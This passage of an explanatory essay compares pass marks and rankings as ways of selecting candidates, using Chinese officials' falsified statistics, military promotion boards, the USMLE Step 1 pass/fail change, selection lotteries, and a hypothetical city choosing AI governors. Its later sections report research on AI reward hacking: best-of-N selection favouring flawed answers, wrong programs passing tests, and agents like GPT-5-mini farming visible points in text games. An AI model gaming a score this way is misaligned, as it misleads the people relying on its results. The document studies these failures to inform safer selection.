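Chang and colleagues tested whether this made growth a worse guide to prosperity. From 2002 to 2008, each additional percentage point of growth in a province was associated with about 1.8 points more revenue growth at its listed companies and 0.9 points more growth in retail sales. From 2011 to 2019, both associations were close to zero. The link between a city's growth and its productivity also disappeared.

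The timing fits with growth targets becoming harder to meet. Before 2008, national growth beat its target by more than two percentage points in almost every year, but after 2010 it was usually within half a point of the target. However, local targets were well above the national one in both periods, so local officials may have felt pressure earlier. New borrowing powers after the 2008 financial crisis also gave them more ways to respond to that pressure, and falling returns on infrastructure could have weakened the link on their own.

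Growth targets seem less strict now. *What can we learn from China's provincial-level GDP targets?* reports that 16 of the 31 provinces missed theirs in 2025. Twenty-one provinces relaxed their targets for 2026, some just by changing "above" a certain rate to "around" it, according to China Services Info's *provinces focus on growth quality*.

### Promoting mayors on figures they reported themselves

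A study of China's One Child Policy comes closest to showing who gets promoted when the measure of performance is distorted. The policy limited most urban couples to one child, and officials enforced it with fines, sterilizations and coerced abortions. Enforcement was among the top priorities when mayors were evaluated, so a "high-ability" mayor in this study is partly someone who was good at carrying out a brutal policy.

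The government set targets for population growth, and mayors reported their own results. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, found that reporting one fewer person of natural increase (births minus deaths) per 1,000 inhabitants raised a mayor's chance of promotion by 13%, about as much as a 10% increase in GDP. Mayors also gained from beating the target, so it was not simply a pass mark.

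The researchers argue that the promotion system was a tournament designed to find able people. In their model, a governor who cares only about total results should reward mayors for each unit of output. A governor who wants to know which mayors are best should hold a contest, which produces less overall but makes strong and weak mayors behave more differently. If promotion is a contest, good results should count for less where there are more rivals, and for more where results are a better measure of ability. The researchers found both patterns.

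They then rebuilt each mayor's performance from census records that the mayors could not manipulate. This measure did not predict promotion. The provinces were trying to promote the best enforcers but in effect chose among mayors more or less at random.

If every mayor had exaggerated by the same proportion, the best would still have ranked first. The census result therefore suggests that some exaggerated much more than others. The census measure could also have been too rough to detect real differences, but Suárez Serrato and colleagues report that the result held when they checked for measurement error.

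Audits helped a little, since mayors falsified less when an audit was more likely to catch them. Surveys in 1988, 1992 and 1997 covered between 0.1% and 0.2% of the population, and the 1992 survey found that officials had left out 18% of births. But the governments did not realize how much they were missing, and full censuses came only about once a decade, too late for most promotions. A city can avoid this delay by checking an AI system's record against information the system never handled, such as suppliers' own accounts, before it promotes the system.

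Ni and Jiang found that younger city leaders produced more real growth than older ones and falsified less. In their model, younger leaders have more to gain from promotion and so should both work harder and cheat more. They probably cheated less because real growth was easier for them to achieve, so they had less need to fake it. The same may not hold for AI systems, since a more capable system may also find exploits more easily.

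### Which rule did more damage?

The death ceilings distorted the figures mostly just under the limit, where provinces bunched, chiefly at the end of the year. Local promotion rules changed little except the number of failures. Growth figures also cluster at the target, but the overstatement extends well beyond that cluster. Ni and Jiang found that from 1999 to 2016, national statistics showed average growth of 9.33% a year, provincial figures 11.06% and prefectural figures 11.73%. Over 18 years, growth at the prefectural rate would produce an economy nearly 50% larger than growth at the national rate. Ni and Jiang attribute the gap to stronger incentives and weaker supervision at lower levels of government.

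This is what one would expect if a ranking rewards every extra point and a ceiling rewards only staying under it, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to prove it. Growth had a target as well as a ranking, and local governments chose their own growth targets while the central authorities set the death ceilings. Deaths should also be harder to falsify than GDP, which would limit the damage under any rule. The penalties differed too, since breaking a province's ceiling created a specific obstacle to promotion, whereas slow growth counted against an official to a disputed degree. None of these studies compares a pass mark and a ranking on the same measure with the same penalty.

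Fisman and Wang suggest that, as with companies that miss their profit targets, a province that exceeded its ceiling was probably in very bad shape, because it had failed despite every opportunity to adjust the count. A pass was little help in judging whether a province was safe or just good at classifying deaths. In the One Child Policy contest, even a top result was almost no help in judging who had performed best.

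A gamed pass mark may therefore still help a city reject the worst AI systems, provided that faking a result by a lot is harder than faking it by a little. It is much less useful for choosing among the systems that pass. Chinese superiors had the same problem, since staying under the death ceiling only kept an official eligible for promotion, and most provinces stayed under it.

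## Does competition return when more candidates pass than there are posts?

A pass mark determines which candidates are eligible for a post. If more of them pass than there are posts, the institution needs a second rule for choosing among them, and the obvious one is to pick those with the highest scores.

Suppose the city sets a pass mark of 75 but gives its posts to the highest scorers. With one post, the system that scored 96 gets it, just as it would under ranked promotion. With two posts, the lowest winning score is 83. The pass mark alone decides the result only if there are at least as many posts as systems that pass. With k posts, a candidate has to pass and also finish in the top k, and its developer works towards whichever is harder.

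### Officers who must be qualified and also better than others

The US armed forces use both a pass mark and a ranking to promote officers. Under *Recommendations for promotion by selection boards*, a section of the United States Code, a board can recommend an officer only if most of its members find that officer both "fully qualified" and among the "best qualified". In the Navy, "fully qualified" means able to do the job at the next rank, and boards decide who is "best qualified" by comparing officers with each other.

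The number of places determines which condition matters more. For boards due to meet in May 2026, the Assistant Secretary of the Navy's *Order Convening the FY-27 Promotion Selection Boards to Consider Staff Corps Officers* set the places for promotion to lieutenant commander, and the Assistant Secretary's companion order did the same for commander, the next rank up. Both give the places as a percentage of the officers "in zone", meaning those whose turn for promotion has come. The table shows five of the nine categories.

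| Category | Places for lieutenant commander | Places for commander |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Corps | 99.7% | 95% |
| Nurse Corps | 99% | 85% |
| Supply Corps | 90% | 80% |
| Civil Engineer Corps | 85% | 78% |
| Limited duty officers (staff) | 75% | 50% |

A Navy doctor up for lieutenant commander has to do little more than meet a standard, while a limited duty officer up for commander has to beat about half the other candidates. The percentages overstate the success rate because officers outside the zone also compete. Boards must give equal consideration to officers above the zone, and they can give up to 10% of the places to exceptional officers from below it.

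Federal law normally limits promotions to 95% of the number of officers in the promotion zone, so officers in most categories still face a little competition even if all of them are fit for the next rank. Congress relaxed this limit on promotions to lieutenant commander or its equivalent, for doctors and dentists in 2023 and for nurses in 2024, if the extra promotions are necessary for "medical readiness". It did not change the "fully qualified" standard. A city that needs more AI systems could likewise add posts without lowering its pass mark.

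Competition can also return after selection. When the service's secretary authorizes it, boards move officers of particular merit up the promotion list, so a doctor who is almost certain of promotion can still gain by standing out. The city would create a similar contest if it let every passing system govern something but gave the top scorer the largest budget.

These documents set rules but do not show how officers respond to them. A change to the licensing exam for American doctors gives better evidence of how people respond.

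### An exam that stopped reporting scores

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts. Step 1 tests basic medical science, and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) tests clinical reasoning. Until January 2022, students got a numerical score on both. A student needed only to pass Step 1 to move towards a licence, but hospitals used the Step 1 score to choose among applicants for residency, the training that follows medical school.

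The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) matches medical graduates with residency posts. In its survey of program directors (NRMP, 2020), the average program received 789 applications for six positions and chose 86 applicants to interview. In deciding whom to invite, 90% of programs used scores on the Step 1 licensing exam, more than used any other factor. Step 1 had always had a pass mark, but the shortage of posts made applicants compete on their scores.

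On January 26, 2022, Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) began reporting only pass or fail. If a pass mark reduces effort beyond what is needed to pass, students should then have stopped working for extra points. First-time pass rates in USMLE's *Performance Data* did fall.

| Year | US schools granting an MD | US schools granting a DO (osteopathic medicine) | Schools outside the US |
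|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98% | 96% | 87% |
| 2021 | 96% | 94% | 82% |
| 2022 | 93% | 89% | 74% |
| 2023 | 92% | 87% | 72% |
| 2024 | 91% | 86% | 73% |
| 2025 | 93% | 89% | 75% |

(Canadian students count with the American ones until 2024 and with the rest of the world in 2025, so the last row is not strictly comparable.)

The national figures can't show how much of the fall in pass rates came from students working less, because other things changed at the same time. USMLE raised the pass mark from 194 to 196 on the day it stopped reporting scores, which explains part of the rise in failures. It also noticed that students had shifted their exam dates around the changeover. Pass rates had already begun to fall in 2021, when students still received scores, and the pandemic had disrupted teaching.

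Denton and Gray (2026), in *Change in Medical Student Preparation for USMLE Step 1 after the Transition*, measured how much work 449 students at one school, in a joint Australian and American program, put into preparing for the exam. Each November, the students took a practice exam and had to reach a score equivalent to a Step 1 pass. They then prepared on their own for a month or two before the real exam. The school paid for a bank of practice questions, so it could count how many each student answered.

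From July to October, students in the pass/fail years answered 26% more questions than earlier students, an average of 2,553 compared with 2,031. In November and December they answered 36% fewer, 1,088 compared with 1,702. The totals for the six months were nearly the same.

The incentive formula predicts the drop at the end for students who were already sure to pass. But it doesn't explain why the later students worked harder before November, since earlier students had to pass the practice exam too. The fall in the school's pass rate from 97% to 93% is also weak evidence by itself, because there were only 22 failures in six years.

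Mark Meyer, a dean at the University of Kansas Medical Center, gave a similar account in Murphy's *As USMLE Step 1 pass rates dip, take these study tips*. He said that students used to be "competing for every point" and that at least some eased off after the change.

### Where the competition went

The change to Step 1 created no new residency posts, so hospitals still had to choose among applicants. According to NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2026), 89% of directors now consider the Step 2 CK score when deciding whom to interview, more than cite any other factor. The figure in 2020 was 78%. A pass in Step 1 was still the leading factor, at 90%, in NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2024).

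Some directors have replaced the lost score with their own pass mark. In 2026, 76% of programs required Step 2 CK before interviewing a student from an MD school, and 26% of those programs set a target score. About one program in five therefore has its own pass mark for these students in addition to the official one.

These surveys had low response rates (18% in 2020 and 2024, and under 13% in 2026), so the directors who answered may not be typical. Those who used the Step 2 CK score rated its importance at 4.0 out of 5 in both 2020 and 2026. More programs seem to look at the score without giving it more weight.

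The shift is clearer in plastic surgery, a very competitive specialty. For *Matching into integrated plastic surgery*, Boyd, Lin and Janis (2025) surveyed 37 directors after the first selection round in which many applicants had no Step 1 score. About 85% said Step 2 CK had become more important, and about half had used it to screen applicants. Two thirds said it was harder to tell applicants apart, and 84% opposed making Step 2 CK pass/fail as well.

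Directors may not act as they say they do. *Analyzing Predictors of Interviews Across Surgical and Nonsurgical Specialties* used Texas records from 2018 to 2024 and found that Step 2 CK scores predicted interviews in every specialty, although honours in hospital placements were the strongest predictor in most. Because the study pools data from before and after the change, it confirms that the score matters but not that it began to matter more.

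By contrast, *Tipping the Scales* (Bird, Godbe and colleagues, 2025), a study of 330 applications to one plastic surgery program, found that neither Step 2 CK scores nor research predicted who got a post among the 193 applicants who had only a pass in Step 1. The predictors were strong letters of recommendation, membership of an honour society and a degree from one of the top 40 research schools. The study covers one program in one year, and its two groups differed a lot. Two thirds of the applicants with a numerical score had taken a year out for research, compared with 18% of those with only a pass. Still, part of the competition may have moved to reputation and connections, which are harder to audit than an exam.

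Students also published more. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *PubMed-Indexed Productivity of Matched Orthopedic Surgery Applicants Before and After Step 1*, searched a medical database for papers by 1,441 orthopedic surgeons in training. Those who took Step 1 before the change had published 1.97 papers each by the end of medical school, compared with 3.70 for those who took it afterwards. Successful applicants went from listing 16.5 papers, talks and abstracts to listing 23.8, more than the 18.4 forecast from the earlier trend. The newer papers attracted no more citations per year than the older ones. This could mean that students were writing more papers but not more useful ones, though newer papers have also had less time to attract citations.

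Here too the cause is uncertain, because the study compares two classes without a control group, and one of them studied during the pandemic. If scarcity causes the rise, the rise should be largest where posts are scarcest. *Publication Volume and Equity in Competitive Surgical Residency Programs* supports this prediction. There are enough residency posts overall, but some specialties have more applicants than posts, and research output seems to be rising in those specialties. However, Chundi and Chinmay (2026), in *Changes in Research Productivity Metrics Among Residency Applicants*, found an average rise of 4.4 items across 23 specialties and similar trends in the less competitive ones. Their study is a student conference paper with only one year of data after the change.

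There is good evidence that hospitals went on comparing applicants, and fairly good evidence that more of them now use Step 2 CK to do it. The evidence is weaker on how much of students' extra research came from the change to pass/fail. The review *Pass/Fail Grading and United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) Step 1 Reform* describes the result as "redistribution of academic signals rather than the elimination of selection pressure". That fits the studies of selection, but no study here measures students' total effort, so the overall pressure could have fallen somewhat even as it shifted to other measures.

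Reporting a pass instead of a score may also have made little difference to an individual applicant's chances. *Association of USMLE Step 1 Pass/Fail Reporting with Interview and Match Outcomes* (Lenze, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) found only a marginal association between pass/fail reporting and interview offers, in a year when a minority of applicants had a pass/fail result.

A city that has one post to fill and announces only which AI systems passed should expect something similar. If three pass, council members will look for another way to choose among them, such as price, the developer's reputation or a public AI leaderboard. Developers will then compete on those criteria, even if the auditors never checked whether the criteria are related to governing well.

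### Drawing lots among those who pass

A lottery among the candidates who pass removes the need for a second measure. It also limits how much selection can favor any one flawed candidate, as Taylor's guarantee shows.

The University of Basel filled professorships partly by lot in the 18th century because powerful families had been controlling appointments. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues describe the rule, which dates from 1718, in *How to prevent leadership hubris* (2020). The university's governing body first decided which candidates were eligible. If two or three were, the university drew lots. If there were more, it divided the professors by lot into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and a final draw decided between the nominees. So when more than three candidates were eligible, they had to compete for nominations before the final draw.

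Berger and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory. They appointed group leaders by competition, by lot, or by a mixture of the two, and measured hubris by giving the leaders chances to abuse their power in decisions with real money at stake. Leaders chosen by the mixture showed significantly less hubris. According to a summary, *Randomly selecting leaders could prove to be a remedy for hubris* (2020), the important difference was among overconfident people, who misused power less when chance had played a part in their selection.

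The explanation is that winning a contest confirms an overconfident person's belief in being exceptional, while a draw reminds the winner that luck played a part. There is no obvious reason why this would work on an AI system, which may not even have information about how the city chose it. A draw may have more effect on the people around the system. Berger and colleagues expect a random element to make board members and journalists more sceptical of "great man" theories too. Similarly, a council might check the work of "one of three systems that passed" more carefully than that of "the best AI in the country", though nobody has tested this.

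Research funders have more practical experience. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that several funders, including the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, set a minimum quality and then draw at random among the proposals that reach it. Funders hope to save time, because panels no longer need to argue over tiny differences between proposals near the funding line. Supporters also expect lotteries to help risky research and reduce the effect of reviewers' biases.

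A lottery still creates a sudden jump in the chance of selection at the pass mark. In the city's example, one more point would raise the chance of the system that scored 74 from zero to 25%. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, measured this effect in real reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Under existing lottery designs, changing one reviewer's score by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

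Under their alternative, the chance of selection rises in a straight line with the score. The institution chooses how steep the line is, then moves it up or down until the chances add up to the number of posts. No chance can go below 0% or above 100%. If the city raises the chance by 2 percentage points per point of score, its five systems have the following chances of selection.

| Score | Chance in a lottery above 75 | Chance on the sloping line |
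|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0% | 1% |
| 74 | 0% | 7% |
| 78 | 33% | 15% |
| 83 | 33% | 25% |
| 96 | 33% | 51% |

An extra point now raises the chance of a post for the system that scored 74 by less than 2 percentage points, instead of 25. Goldberg and colleagues proved that this design comes close to the best possible trade-off between stability and choosing the highest scorers. But it gives systems that failed a small chance of a post, and if the city excludes them, the cliff at the pass mark returns. It also raises the chance for the system that scored 96 from a third to a half, which is a problem if that score comes from an exploit. A smoother rule reduces the incentive to gain extra points near the pass mark but loses some of the lottery's protection against extreme scores.

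### Objections from merit and legitimacy

The main objection to a lottery is that it can pass over a clearly better candidate. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* proposes that, to prevent this, a funder should not support a proposal while rejecting one that clearly dominates it. A plain lottery among all candidates who pass can violate this condition. A resident harmed by a mistake from the system that scored 78 could reasonably ask why the city didn't use the one that scored 96.

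Some funders address this by estimating a range for each proposal's quality and using the lottery only where the ranges overlap. Suppose the auditors think their marks are accurate to within 6 points. The ranges for the marks of 78 and 83 overlap, but the range for the 96 starts at 90, above both, so the candidate who scored 96 gets the post without a draw. That is sensible if the auditors' errors are ordinary noise. But the 6-point margin doesn't account for a mark inflated by exploiting the audit, so the rule would remove the lottery's protection in the case that worried the city.

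The merit objection is therefore only as strong as the city's confidence that very large errors are rare.

Legitimacy is a separate matter. In classical Athens, officials were citizens, and choosing them by lot gave ordinary people a share of power that rich families would otherwise have monopolized. A lottery among AI systems would share contracts among developers without giving residents any more control over their government. It would also protect less against favouritism if officials decided who entered the draw. The city would need a better argument for a lottery than fairness to the candidates, such as lower risk, and residents would still have to accept AI government.

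AI adds a practical problem, since a developer can enter the lottery many times. If three developers each have one passing system, each has a 33% chance. If one submits eight slightly different versions that all pass, its chance rises to 80%. The city could draw a developer first and then one of its systems, but it would also have to watch for companies that enter under several names.

### One model in every post

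Adding posts reduces competition among officers because each officer can fill only one, but a developer can copy a passing AI system into every post. Suppose three systems pass and ten city departments each want an AI governor. If every department takes the top scorer, the one that scored 96 gets all ten posts and the other two get none, so the systems compete as intensely as they would for one post.

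Copying also makes a pass worth more. In the earlier example, a developer for whom promotion was worth $10 million stopped improving its system's score at about 12 points above the bar. If passing could win it ten such posts, worth $100 million, it would continue to about 24 points above. The incentive to improve still fades as the score rises above the bar, but the score must rise twice as far before the developer stops. The extra margin might come only partly from honest safety work.

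Suppose one of the three passing systems has a hidden exploit. The city could draw once for all ten departments or separately for each.

| | One draw for all ten departments | A separate draw for each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of departments with the exploit | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Chance that at least one has it | 33% | 98% |
| Chance that all ten have it | 33% | 1 in 59,049 |

Separate draws for each department and one draw for all of them lead to the same average number of compromised departments. Separate draws are better if the city can survive a failure in a few departments and learn from it, for instance when one system overpays suppliers. If a single compromised department could ruin the city, one draw is better because it gives a better chance that no department is compromised.

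The city could also limit each model to two or three departments. This would recreate the scarcity that exists among human candidates and leave room for several developers. But the city would have to audit and maintain more systems, and some departments would get a system that barely passed. The limit would achieve little if the systems were all versions of the same underlying model.

### Racing to pass first

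If the first system to pass gets the post, developers compete on speed. Suppose a city post is worth $10 million to the developer that wins it, and two developers each need a year to build a system that can pass the city's test, plus three months to check it for dangerous behaviour that the test doesn't cover. If both do the checks, each has an even chance of winning, worth $5 million on average. If only one skips them, it finishes first and gets the $10 million. If both skip them, each has an even chance again, but the city gets an unchecked system.

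Each developer does better by skipping the checks, whatever the other one does. Under the pass mark, developers have no reason to score 96, but they do have a reason to reach 75 as early as possible. This could be worse for the city than a ranking, because a developer in a ranked contest has a reason to take the extra three months if they would raise its score.

The closing date suggested earlier, with entries tested in random order, would also remove most of this incentive if it leaves enough time for the checks. The city would also need to give developers a fair chance in later rounds. If replacing an AI governor is expensive, the first winner may keep the post for years, and developers will cut corners to make the first closing date. With fixed terms and a new draw at the end of each, developers would lose less by missing a round. The city could also make a developer wait six months after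 a failed attempt, which would penalize entering a system before it is ready.

### When rivals move the bar

So far the city's pass mark has stayed fixed, but a neighbouring city could attract developers by accepting a score of 70, and the first city might then lower its own pass mark to keep up. AI companies and governments have already changed their safety rules with competition in mind.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards a potentially dangerous model needs before release. The new version allows the company to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to first confirming that the risks had really changed and to publicly acknowledging any adjustment. Adopting this provision did not itself lower any requirement.

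Anthropic went further in February 2026. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, even if other developers did not pause. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

Governments compete too. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that required developers to report safety test results to the government for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold only triggered a duty to report, so it was not a pass mark. Three days later, he signed a second order that made American dominance in AI a goal of the new policy, so international rivalry was part of the stated reason for the change.

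Anthropic's argument has some force, because a city that refuses every system below 75 while its neighbours accept 70 may have little effect on how developers behave and may lose whatever benefits the systems bring. But every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the bar falls everywhere without anyone having decided that the lower level is safe. A bar that depends on what rivals do also becomes partly a ranking, because a developer or a city needs only to be no worse than the others.

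One possible protection is to have different bodies set the standard, choose the number of posts and judge the candidates, as happens when military officers are promoted. Congress requires that an officer be fully qualified, the service decides how many places there are, and a separate board judges the candidates, so a service that is short of officers can't drop the requirement. Similarly, a state legislature could set a minimum score for all its cities and let each city decide how many AI governors it wants. That would stop neighbouring cities in the state from competing by lowering the score, but states and countries could still compete that way.

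## What do AI systems do when optimized against a pass mark or a ranking?

Researchers can often check an AI system's work, whereas they could not check how safe a Chinese province really was in a year when it met its ceiling. They can give a model thousands of questions with known answers, let an imperfect judge choose among its replies, vary the strength of the selection, and count how many of the chosen replies are right.

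### Taking the best of N answers

The most common ranking inside AI systems is best-of-N sampling. A model writes N answers to a question. A second model, the reward model, fills the role of the city's auditors by scoring the answers, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* showed in 2022 that true quality can rise and then fall as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, under common conditions, quality changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

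In one test, a small model wrote 60,000 answers to one prompt, and the researchers reversed the order of the judge's scores among its highest-rated answers. If the reversal affects the top 5%, the highest-scoring of 10 random answers falls in that group 40% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 does so 92% of the time. An answer drawn at random from the top 20% falls there 25% of the time, however many answers the model writes.

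*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the fall on three sets of reasoning problems, using a small language model and up to 512 answers per question. It also tested a remedy, pessimistic selection, which marks down answers unlike those the reward model normally scores. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal representations of ordinary answers. Its predictions are less accurate for unusual answers, and the method subtracts points in proportion to the error.

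The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Problems | Reward model, best result at any N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

One arithmetic question asked for the difference in weight between two people's laundry. Among 1,000 answers, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, numbered solution that mixed up two of the people and got 50 pounds instead of 100. The penalty moved that solution down to 996th place.

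On the hardest problems, picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model's scores made the choice worse. But familiar answers are not always right. A city that applied this penalty for unfamiliar answers to AI governors would also lower the score of a system that had found a better way to run a budget. Pessimistic selection improves the measure, but it still ranks the candidates and picks the top scorer.

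### How often does the fall happen?

*Whether or Where?* found it much less often. Besides running simulations, the paper tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. The reward model's top-rated answers were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. One of those six reward models did best when choosing from 2 answers and had lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy when choosing from 32. For three others, a random answer was better than the top-rated one, however many answers there were to choose from.

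The same researchers had a model write 256 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH-500, two of the sets that Yu and colleagues used. None of the four reward models they tested showed a clear fall when it could see the question normally. The most likely reason the results differ is that the two teams used different judges, although they also used different models to write the answers.

Accuracy can also start to fall beyond the largest N anyone has tested. At N = 64, about half of all choices come from the top 1% of the judge's scores, a region that hardly affects its average accuracy. *Whether or Where?* therefore recommends checking the top of the range separately and limiting N where the judge fails. Limits chosen on half the data and tested on the other half raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations, but by less than 1 point across all 65.

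### Drawing from the top instead of taking the top

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, mathematically compare a pass mark with best-of-N. They use a quantilizer as the pass mark, drawing at random from the answers that score in the top 1/M.

The measure of a rule here is its win rate, which is how often its choice is truly better than a random answer. If the judge puts 1% of random pairs in the wrong order, the win rate it reports can exceed the true one by at most 1% times the largest factor by which the rule raises any answer's probability. For a random draw from the top 10%, that factor is 10, so the limit is 10 percentage points however many answers are sampled. For the best of N answers, the limit rises with N and reaches 50 points when N is 50.

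Sriraman and Block also prove that best-of-N, with N chosen well, gets close to the best win rate any method can guarantee, so the bar can't guarantee a much higher one. The bar protects against choosing too large an N, but it still requires someone to choose M. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual method where that protection isn't needed.

A pass mark can also save work. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), the model stops generating answers once one scores high enough, which achieved the same reward as best-of-N with 15–35% fewer answers on average. But a pass mark set to match the top score selects about as strongly as a ranking, so it offers little extra protection if the scores are wrong.

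Khalaf and colleagues tested a compromise, soft best-of-N, in which every answer has a chance of being chosen that rises with its score. Among the city's five systems, one version would give the system that scored 96 a 61% chance, the one that scored 83 a 17% chance and the one that scored 71 a 5% chance. In the experiment with the faulty top 5%, a well-chosen degree of softness gave about 10% more true reward than taking the top answer, starting at around N = 50. Finding that degree requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known, and the city lacks that information for AI governors.

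### Trying again until something passes

Software tests are a pure pass mark, because a program gains nothing by doing more than passing. A model can keep writing programs until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this method on two sets of programming problems whose tests cover only part of what a program should do. Some wrong programs pass these tests, and more attempts don't make a false pass less likely. Once the researchers counted the harm from wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

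An invented example shows why so few attempts can be best. Suppose a model is given 100 problems. It has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 problems on any attempt, and it cannot solve the other 50. Any wrong program has a 5% chance of passing.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 3 |
| 3 | 50 | 7 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 46 |

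After three attempts, the model has solved nearly everything it can solve. Almost every later pass is false, because the remaining problems are mostly ones it can't solve. A city that lets developers resubmit systems until they pass has the same problem, since the good systems pass early and later submissions are mostly bad ones.

Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no number of attempts lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. Both can be true. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its errors pass, 29% of its passing outputs are wrong. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its errors pass, only 5% of its passing outputs are wrong. The strong model is safer overall, but the test misses twice as large a share of its errors. A city that keeps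 the same audit for years as models improve should expect it to catch a smaller share of the remaining failures.

### A safety bar with a ranking above it

A city might set a pass mark for safety and choose the most capable system among those that pass. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule like this on a simulated robot arm. The robot had to complete 60 tasks while avoiding contact with things such as nearby obstacles or a simulated human hand. An AI model proposed up to 75 movements at a time, and a second simulation predicted what each would do. The researchers deliberately added errors to the predictions, such as wrong object positions, then checked each chosen movement in an accurate simulation.

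With faulty predictions, going from one proposal to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for accurate predictions. The share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for accurate predictions. More proposals therefore helped on average, but the faults removed most of the safety benefit. Results on some tasks got much worse. In one that involved handing over a soda, safe completions fell from 5 in 10 runs to 1 in 10 as proposals rose from 5 to 75, though the researchers picked this task because it showed the effect strongly.

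They then applied a safety bar, which rejected every movement with a predicted violation, and chose the most useful of the rest. The number of decisions in which the chosen movement was actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75. With more proposals, there were more movements that looked safe and scored well but broke a safety rule. Part of the rise may be because the count leaves out moments when no proposal looked safe, which would be more common with only five proposals.

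Ranking the movements that pass the safety bar affects the risk of choosing an unsafe one. If the robot chose at random among the movements that looked safe, that risk would not depend on how many it had to choose from. Khattar and colleagues did not test random choice, but they tested soft selection on the combined score for safety and usefulness, with 75 proposals.

| Fault in the predictions | Safe completions, top scorer | Safe completions, soft selection | Violations, top scorer | Violations, soft selection |
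|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Errors in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

This is the most direct experimental evidence here that weaker selection can give better results from the same candidates. The gains are modest. Each row uses a different degree of softness because no single setting was best for every fault. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit under the first two faults.

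Language models can combine pass marks and rankings in a similar way. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which draws on satisficing, sets thresholds in advance for some of the qualities it scores as a model writes.

### Training on a pass/fail reward

Unlike selection, training changes what the model tends to do. With a pass/fail reward, each attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so the average reward equals the chance of passing. No single attempt can earn more than 1, but training still pushes the chance of passing as high as it can.

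A simple version of such training keeps the attempts that pass a test and teaches the model to imitate them. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses an exploit that always passes, while real work passes half the time. The exploit is about twice as common among the passing attempts as among all attempts. If the model learns to reproduce the passing mixture exactly, the exploit's odds double each time the process repeats.

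| Rounds of training | Share of exploits if real work passes 50% of the time | Share of exploits if real work passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 97% |

Applying a pass mark once changes the share of exploits only to a limited extent, but training applies it repeatedly, each time to a pool that the previous round has already changed. In practice the model would also get better at the real work, which would slow the exploit's spread and could stop it if real work eventually passed every time. A difficult test is therefore riskier to train on than an easy one with the same flaw, because the model takes longer to learn to pass it with real work.

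Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied how training on a flawed reward affects behaviour. They gave language models small grid-based games in text form. Each game showed the model one score and kept a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In a boat race, the aim was to complete laps, but the visible points came from stepping on arrows along the way. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off the same arrow. In a game with a hazardous shortcut, it averaged 28 visible points and only 13 hidden ones.

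Those models had no training on the games and no instructions about the goal, so some of the failures may have been misunderstandings. When the researchers told a second model to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22. A third model reached 48 without being told, so explaining the task closed about half of the gap between those two models.

They then trained four smaller models on the visible score. That score rose reliably, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes got worse. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding habit quickly, and they settled into it before discovering the safer way to play. Larger models (within the range tested), different prompts and more encouragement to explore did not fix this. The visible scores were running totals of points, so the study shows the effect of training on a bad measure but not how much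 a cap would have helped.

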